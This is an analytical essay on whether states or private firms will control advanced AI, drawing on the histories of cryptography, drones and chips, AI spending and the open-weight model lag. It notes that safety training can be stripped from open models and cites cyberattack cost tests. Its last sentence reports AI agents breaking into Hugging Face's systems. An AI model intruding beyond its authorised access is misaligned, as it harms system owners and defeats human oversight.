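American officials tried to slow the publication of cryptography research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman's group could break export law. The talk went ahead after Hellman's university consulted its lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it after he protested publicly.

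In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that companies use the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let officials with legal authority recover the key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat the system. The chip checked the data that officials needed with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could find false data that passed the check by trying up to about 65,000 possibilities. Few private customers wanted the chip, since they could get encryption without a government key.

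Export rules were the government's other tool. The United States classed strong encryption as a weapon, so companies often sold foreigners a weaker version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in about eight days by searching with idle computers. Meanwhile, foreign companies could sell strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free encryption program, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him, and in 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book.

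On 14 January 2000, the US government let companies export most strong encryption after a review. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the computer industry saw this as a victory after a long struggle. Researchers had broken the secret agencies' near-monopoly on cryptography more than 20 years earlier, but it probably took companies with a large export business to get the law changed.

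Nuclear secrets had leaked too, but building a hydrogen bomb also required fissile material, while someone who learned an encryption method could use it on a computer he already owned. Police had no plant or shipment to look for, and each copy cost almost nothing. Intelligence agencies lost control over who could use encryption, but they could still spy on many of its users by stealing keys, hacking devices or demanding data from companies. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggest that they did so on a large scale.

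### Small drones

Small drones depend on parts that the smartphone industry made cheap, including cameras, batteries, motion sensors and satellite-navigation chips. In the 2010s DJI, a Chinese company, used such parts to make easy-to-fly drones for photographers and came to dominate the consumer market.

Islamic State was among the first armed groups to use consumer drones widely. In 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul the group dropped grenades from small quadcopters. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said in 2017 that the group had for a time held tactical superiority in the airspace below American aircraft. The drone maker DJI changed its software to stop flights in parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could modify it.

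DJI also failed to keep its drones out of Ukraine. It suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying its drones through resellers. Both armies also began using huge numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target through video goggles. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025 for roughly $2.6 billion, or under $600 each. Private firms and workshops, many of them new, built most of these drones.

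An armed group can afford a few hundred drones at that price, but not several million, and it would struggle to replace its losses. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, largely because Russia was jamming their radio signals. Both armies have since changed frequencies repeatedly and flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. Ukraine also created a separate military branch for unmanned systems and rewards units for confirmed hits with points they can exchange for more drones.

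Cheap drones have made armed groups more dangerous without making them the equals of a well-organised army. In Myanmar, rebels used modified commercial drones to help overrun army bases in 2023, but they quickly lost their advantage. The army acquired more drones and jammers, many of them from China, and recovered much lost ground. A rebel or criminal group doesn't have to win such a contest to attack a police station, however.

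Many drone parts come from China, which has restricted exports of some drones and components since 2023. The restrictions give Beijing some control over supply and have raised costs in Ukraine, but they have not stopped production there. A motor or camera for a toy looks much like one for a weapon, and many sellers handle both.

### States, firms and researchers

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, argues that technologies with both great economic value and security importance follow a distinct political pattern. Her model describes how, throughout a technology's life cycle, the goals, resources and constraints of states, firms and researchers bring them together or into conflict. She draws on the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

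Different groups held the initial advantage in different cases. In aerospace, the American state paid for early work and bought most of what companies made. Serious conflict came later, when the companies wanted to sell more abroad. In biotechnology, researchers acted first: in 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the next year a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions. The government then issued safety rules, but these bound only the research it funded, and companies followed them largely by choice. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so its armed forces had less reason to compete for control of biotechnology than of cryptography.

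These histories suggest that researchers have the most influence while few people understand a technology, and that firms gain influence once it makes money. Neither kind of influence is the same as military power. Three American cases are also a weak basis for predicting AI, because companies funded most recent AI work before the government was a large customer.

### Does a small customer have to accept the seller's terms?

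Thompson gives an economic reason for that difference. In TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), he recalls that in Intel's early days Noyce decided the company would sell chips to the government but not design any for it. Government contracts brought guaranteed orders, but the volume was small and the government took the intellectual property. Designing for businesses and consumers would fund faster improvement, and the government would end up with better chips than if it had commissioned its own.

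Thompson thinks this applies even more strongly to AI. He compares government contracts worth single-digit billions with industry investment approaching a trillion dollars a year, and says companies can sustain such spending only by selling to everyone. Because nuclear weapons began as a government programme, everyone assumed from the start that the government would control them. AI companies started as private businesses with many customers, and expect to set their own terms.

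The chip figures support Thompson's point about mass markets, but they also show that the government was the only buyer in 1962. Intel, founded in 1968, could concentrate on civilian customers because earlier public orders had brought prices down. Governments also have power that doesn't depend on their purchases, as Thompson stresses when he argues that states will not tolerate private superweapons. Washington, for example, had power over Huawei despite buying very few of its chips.

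### Scale with and without a choke point

Growing civilian demand weakened the state's position as a customer in every case, but its effect on production depended on fixed costs. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, so the growing market ended up with a handful of suppliers that governments could monitor and regulate. Encryption software cost so little to copy that growth only added users and sellers. Drone makers fall in between because they buy cheap parts from many firms, but a large share of those firms are in one country.

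A choke point does not necessarily return control to the government that first paid for the technology. The United States paid for much of the early chip industry and still has authority over essential equipment, but it needed Dutch cooperation to keep ASML's best machines out of China. China has more control over the supply of small drones than the United States, whose armed forces pioneered larger ones.

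Governments can track the chips that developers need to train advanced AI, but a published model would be about as hard to recall as the encryption program PGP.

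## Can private firms outspend states on advanced AI?

Private firms already invest far more in AI than any government spends on military research. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, after their third-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, up from at least $640 billion planned in January. The Pentagon requested about $143 billion for research, development and testing in the 2025 financial year. But only part of the companies' money pays for frontier models, and they can keep spending only while investors expect a profit and governments let them have chips, land and electricity.

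### What a frontier model costs

A developer's best-known expense is the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Analysts estimate its cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the cost of using one chip for an hour. A run that used 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost $480 million. That figure includes only a small part of the chips' price, because they can do other work for years afterwards. Buying the hardware outright would cost about $3.5 billion at the price Pilz and colleagues estimate for xAI's Colossus.

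Nobody outside the companies knows what the latest training runs cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. Epoch AI's newer estimates, charted by the writer Dror Poleg, put the most expensive known run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. At 2.4-fold a year, the increase would have been roughly eighteenfold. Growth may have slowed, or the most expensive runs may be missing from the estimates, since developers of closed models seldom disclose how many chips they used.

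Experiments cost much more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for models it released. The rest went to testing how methods work at larger scale, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. A rival that learns which experiments succeeded can skip many of them, which is one reason the cost of a given capability falls.

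In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the development cost of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and similar models to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Electricity is a small expense, but getting a grid connection for a large data centre can take years.

Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of three developers, including two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

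| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. It assumes 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, close to the $4.6 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* later reported.

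Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27%. Free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most $640 million by the magazine's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not break down this remainder, so outsiders still cannot tell what any single model cost.

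Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the same six months. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving them, and 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and resellers' cut. Most of its computing bill was therefore a fixed cost, which it could spread over more customers as sales grew.

### How this compares with military budgets

The table compares the midpoint of the four companies' spending range for 2026, $730 billion, with government military spending. The military figures are SIPRI's for 2024, except for the Pentagon's research request.

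| Government spending | Amount | The companies' $730 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all military spending | $997 billion | 0.7 |
| United States, military research and testing (2025 request) | $143 billion | 5.1 |
| China, all military spending (estimate) | $314 billion | 2.3 |
| Britain, all military spending | $82 billion | 8.9 |

The United States still spends more on its armed forces than the four companies invest, and President Trump has proposed a defence budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. But most of a defence budget pays for wages, fuel, maintenance and existing weapons. A government would have to cut some of that, raise taxes or borrow before it could put a comparable sum into AI.

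The four companies' $730 billion is about 2.3% of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion. That is between five and six times the share that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme took in its most expensive year. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2009 that each project took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. The Manhattan Project spent roughly $0.94 billion in 1944, when GDP was about $224 billion, and Apollo spent about $3 billion in 1966, when GDP was a little over $800 billion.

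This comparison is loose because much of the money has little to do with frontier models. Amazon's total includes warehouses, all four companies build data centres for ordinary business customers or their own services, and Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10–15%. Some of the money also goes to buildings outside the United States.

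Counting only the two leading specialist developers gives a much lower figure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of the year, which implies a total of almost $19 billion for that period. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's third-quarter costs at nearly $10 billion. If its fourth quarter is similar, the two companies will have spent around $80 billion in the year. That is about 0.25% of American GDP, a smaller share than either government project reached at its peak.

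That figure is too low for frontier AI as a whole because it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their machines, so a year's bill covers only part of what the machines cost, whereas the Manhattan Project paid for its plants at once. The true share must lie between 0.25% and 2.3%. Even near the bottom of that range, private firms are paying for an effort comparable in scale to Apollo.

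### Who owns the machines

Governments once owned most of the fastest AI computers, but companies expanded theirs more quickly. Pilz and colleagues found in April 2025 that the leading private systems had grown about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. This difference helps explain how companies came to own about 80% of the computing performance in the study's dataset. El Capitan, the largest public system, had about 22% of the performance of Colossus.

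The US government owns El Capitan and uses it at Livermore, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of the estimated price of Colossus, and the government could have paid for something larger. The shift to private ownership therefore reflects what governments chose to buy and is weak evidence of the most they could afford. The dataset might also miss secret military systems, though one as large as Colossus would be hard to hide because it would need as much electricity as a city.

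### How firms can pay

DuPont had no reason to build Hanford with its own money, because only the government could lawfully buy plutonium. AI developers have millions of civilian customers, and the largest investors in data centres already had profitable businesses in advertising, software and shopping. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft took in $498 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Their investment over the same period came to $496.7 billion. (Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion, probably because he includes some leases.)

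The specialist developers now have large incomes too. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By 31 October its sales were running at an annual rate of $81 billion (Mint, *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*). OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. If that is right, the two companies' combined annual sales rate is about the size of the Pentagon's research budget, although those sales also have to cover the cost of serving customers.

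Capital markets also let these companies spend future income. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, having raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. A private sale to investors including Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD raised another $26 billion. Together, the sales raised $107.3 billion, more than Britain spent on its armed forces in 2024. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the public sale a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Hindustan Times gives SpaceX's total as $86 billion, so the record may depend on which shares one counts.

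A company can raise a sum the size of a defence budget by selling shares without giving investors control, much as Musk did at SpaceX. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Amodei and his six co-founders hold votes that give them some protection from public investors.

### What happens if investors lose confidence?

Companies depend more on investors as their spending overtakes their income. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were about $45 billion short in the same quarter of 2026. The four largest data-centre owners lost almost $900 billion in market value after announcing their results. Of the four, only Microsoft still took in more cash than it spent. Alphabet, Google's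 parent company, planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

The gap may widen. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the biggest data-centre companies could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available for it. SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Its revenue in 2025 was less than $20 billion, so investors or lenders would have to provide most of the money.

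Anthropic had promised about $895 billion for future purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing, by the time it amended its prospectus in November. That is 11 years of revenue at October's rate of sales. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time. Five customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue, and Goldman Sachs expects 2030 to be the first full year in which the company generates more cash than it spends.

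Anthropic's immediate position is better than these figures make it look. The payments are spread over about a decade, and its revenue has been growing fast. From early 2027, it can cancel one of the largest deals, worth up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX, at 90 days' notice. At the end of September, before the listing, it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its reported net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year is mostly an accounting charge, which grew because investors valued the company more highly. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day of trading even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows.

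AI developers raise some of their money from their own suppliers, a weakness that is harder to measure. Amazon owns about 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing capacity. When a developer spends a supplier's investment on that supplier's services, the supplier reports higher sales, which may raise its share price and help it invest again. Critics call this circular financing. It can pay for data centres that customers use, but it also means that a disappointment at one company could reduce the money available to several others.

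Growth also becomes harder as the leading developers use more of the world's chips. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five, after which they can grow only about as fast as the industry. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. Even if investment stopped growing, the companies would still add chips each year.

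A crash would not necessarily leave advanced AI to governments. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s left useful infrastructure after share prices fell. Chips lose value faster than cables, but a failed developer's machines and staff would still attract a richer company. A government could acquire them too, perhaps for much less than it would cost to build the same capacity from scratch.

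### Land, power and chips

However much money a company has, it needs permission to build data centres. Marciniak describes how Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres because their rapid growth was straining the electricity system. Ohio introduced special tariffs to make large data centres bear more of the risk of new infrastructure. In Chile, an environmental court required officials to consider climate effects when assessing a project in Santiago. New housing has been delayed in parts of London where developers compete with data centres for grid capacity.

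These local powers are fairly weak on their own, since a company that meets resistance in one place can often build in another. They matter more as the projects grow. OpenAI rented data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and forecasts more than ten gigawatts in 2027. That is more than the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, so OpenAI will need cooperation from many utilities and planning authorities.

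National governments have more control over chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares them with the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that restricts nuclear exports. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The paper proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight of its training runs. Such a rule would limit a company's computing power whatever its revenue, but it would not give the government a frontier model of its own.

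### Which states could match the spending?

Matching all four companies' spending would cost the United States about 2.3% of GDP a year. The federal deficit is already more than twice that size, so Washington could probably find the money, but Congress would have to agree to new taxes, cuts elsewhere or more debt. China would need nearly 4% of its GDP, a heavy but not impossible burden for a government that already directs much of the country's investment. In 2024 it set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, to spend over several years.

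The European Union's combined economy is about as large as China's, but its members control most of the taxes and do not share an army. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI and expected private investors to provide most of it. No single European country could come close to matching the four companies' investment, which equals almost a fifth of British GDP.

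Matching one leading developer is much easier. OpenAI's $50 billion for compute is about 5% of American military spending, 16% of China's and 61% of Britain's. Britain could raise that sum with a little over 1% of its GDP, but it would have to make a national model a very high priority. At that price, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, worth around $2 trillion, could cover the cost for decades, and the funds of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could cover it for at least several years. But the annual cost has been tripling at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, so a country that could afford the first year might be unable to afford the third. Pilz and colleagues projected that, on past trends, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power.

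Money alone would not let these countries catch up. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but needed American approval to import the chips for it. China has money and engineers, but American export controls limit what it can buy, and its own factories still make fewer advanced chips than its developers want.

Even the United States would have to wait for AI chips. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. A government that suddenly tried to match the companies' spending would bid against them for the same chips, so much of its money would go on higher prices until suppliers could expand. Washington could order American suppliers to serve it first, but it would then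 be relying on legal power rather than greater spending.

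## Do falling costs carry AI capabilities beyond the leading firms?

Frontier models keep getting more expensive to build, but better chips and training methods keep lowering the cost of matching what the best models could do a few years ago. A group willing to stay a few years behind may therefore need fairly little money.

### How long would a smaller group have to wait?

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs *C* today, and that this cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. A group with a budget of *B* can afford the capability after *t* years, where

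*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

and ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability costs $1 billion and the group has $10 million, *C*/*B* is 100. The group has to wait about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and about 2.6 years if it falls sixfold. With $100 million and a threefold fall, it would wait 2.1 years, so ten times the money only halves the wait.

Most published evidence puts *g*, the factor by which the cost of training a system to a given level of performance falls each year, between 2.5 and 7.5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, cites an image-recognition system that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. It also cites a claim by the company Mosaic that it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold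 a year.

For language models more generally, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If chips also deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years, the combined *g* is about 4, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5. The group with $10 million would then wait 2.3 to 4.9 years.

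Even the longer wait may be an underestimate. These estimates cover only the final training run, but a latecomer also has to pay for some experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some new methods save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so costs may fall more slowly for a small group than for a large company.

After that wait, the group will have reached only today's frontier. If the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of *h* each year, the group can now train roughly what the leaders had ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*gh*) years ago. With *g* at 3 and *h* at 2.4 (Epoch AI's older estimate for the largest training runs), a group with a hundredth of the leaders' budget can train a model about 2.3 years behind theirs. If the group's budget stays at $10 million while the leaders keep spending more, its lag grows to 4.2 years by the time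 it can train today's frontier models.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate their access and performance effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want the same new capability. The investor gets it first, the company later and the individual last (the access effect). By then, the investor's models can do much more (the performance effect). Rising budgets and secrecy both widen this lead. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

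The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger model adds almost nothing. Some military tasks may be similar. A drone that already recognises tanks reliably doesn't need the latest frontier model. But in a contest between attackers and defenders of a computer network, a slightly better model could decide who wins.

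### How far behind are open-weight models?

The formula assumes a group trains its own model. But a group can instead download an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it found the average gap in scores between open and closed models was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

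Governments run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested programming, science and mathematics as well as hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). An earlier CAISI test put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Newer cyber figures from Barry, published by Epoch AI in October, put open-weight models six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open-weight models had taken to reach earlier frontier scores.

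| Date | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| May 2026 | Leading models, average | Overall | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Barry |
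| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Frontier scores | 93 days | Raschka |

These figures differ too much to show whether the gap is closing. In the spring of 2026, CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's new model was twice Epoch AI's average. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025 and thinks it has since narrowed, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's new range. First impressions of a model can also mislead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the best American models at hacking.

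Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 both scored about 91% on a public science test. On a private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also raises the possibility that private tests overstate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

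The short lag also depends on companies choosing to publish their models. Epoch AI notes that Meta promoted open models in 2024 but later moved towards closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, a group with $10 million would keep the models it had already downloaded but might have to wait years for new capabilities.

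### Learning from a rival's answers

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and these companies are closer to the frontier than expected from their budgets. By the formula above, a company with a tenth of the leaders' money would lag by about 14 months if costs fall threefold a year, or 10 months if they fall sixfold. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

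Individual models show the same thing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. The two models have similar scores. Progress at the rates above can't explain such a large reduction in so short a time, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

Latecomers save some effort by knowing that a method works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Latecomers can also send a competitor's stronger model many questions, record the answers, and train their own model to give similar ones. The industry loosely calls this distillation.

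DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba on R1's answers. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80%, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy because the savings vary enormously from test to test.

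Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close behind through large-scale copying of American models and by exploiting loopholes in export controls. It has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Some of the numbers are at least plausible. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of text from Claude, about 25 times as much as it takes to distil R1.

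Distillation helps a company catch up with the owner of a stronger model but gives it little chance of overtaking that owner, who can also make distillation harder. American companies have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning and block suspicious users, and they can keep their best models to themselves or a few customers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

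### A copied model still needs chips

Someone who downloads or steals a model gets all of its parameters, but can run only as many copies as their chips allow. Suppose a server costs $400,000 and can run 50 agents at once. An armed group that spends $4 million on ten servers can run 500 agents, while a company with 100,000 servers can run five million. The company can try far more approaches to a problem, have agents check one another's work, and assign many of them to improve the next model.

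*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's AI power by its total computing capacity as well as by how many frontier models it has. It compares this with air power, which depends on how many aircraft a country has as well as how modern they are. On that measure, a country that downloads another's best model gains no computing capacity, just as a country that obtains the latest aircraft design gains no aircraft.

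But a group that wants to cause harm may not need many copies. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. For $1 million, a group could pay for about 12,000 attempts with Opus or 840,000 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek got less far in the attack. It could also rent the servers. Limited computing is therefore a serious disadvantage for anyone trying to match a state, but matters much less to a criminal looking for a poorly defended hospital to attack.

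### Are advanced chips like fissile material?

The comparison works best for training frontier models, which requires chips from very few suppliers and a data centre too large to hide easily. An armed group could not assemble 100,000 chips in one place without somebody noticing. Governments can therefore watch the largest AI projects much as they watch enrichment plants.

Chips are harder to count than nuclear material. Manufacturers sell millions of them every year to ordinary businesses, while there is almost no commercial trade in weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a state with much less may have no weapon. Computing has no such threshold, because a developer with fewer chips can still train a weaker model or take longer to train the same one.

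Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Inspectors would consider that much uncertainty about plutonium disastrous. Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used remotely, so a Chinese company can rent them in another country without moving them across a border.

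Controls on chips have one advantage over controls on plutonium, which remains usable for decades. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that depends on smuggling them has to keep doing it. But while a bomb uses up its fissile material, a finished model can run on other chips in any number of places.

By late 2026, American export controls had made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive but had not stopped it. The United States had also applied the controls inconsistently. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

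The US later tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, describes unused capacity in the region and an alleged delay to new models from Zhipu, the company behind GLM. DeepSeek was moving to Huawei's chips, which meant adapting its software. The article estimates that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. It attributes this partly to new defences against distillation, so export controls would explain only part of the increase. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that nine months may be too high.

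Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls. A lag of a few months in model quality is also weak evidence of how much AI China can run. A Chinese company that can train a good model but lacks the chips to run millions of copies will look close to the frontier in tests while having much less AI to use. The controls may have affected the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model.

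Nuclear controls stopped armed groups but only delayed determined states. Chip controls also delay states, but they barely affect an armed group that wants to run a published model on a few servers. Such a group may soon need only a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on one matched frontier models within a year or less.

### Who gains from a lag of months?

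Small firms get useful models without paying to train them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that open-weight models like these are cheap because any company with servers can offer them, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers benefit, but every firm can get the same model, so it gives none of them an independent source of military power.

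Open-weight models give armed groups and criminals the ability to do harm sooner, and no provider can cut them off. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training. Because open models lag behind the best closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to prepare, though how much this helps depends on how quickly they act. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, did so when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

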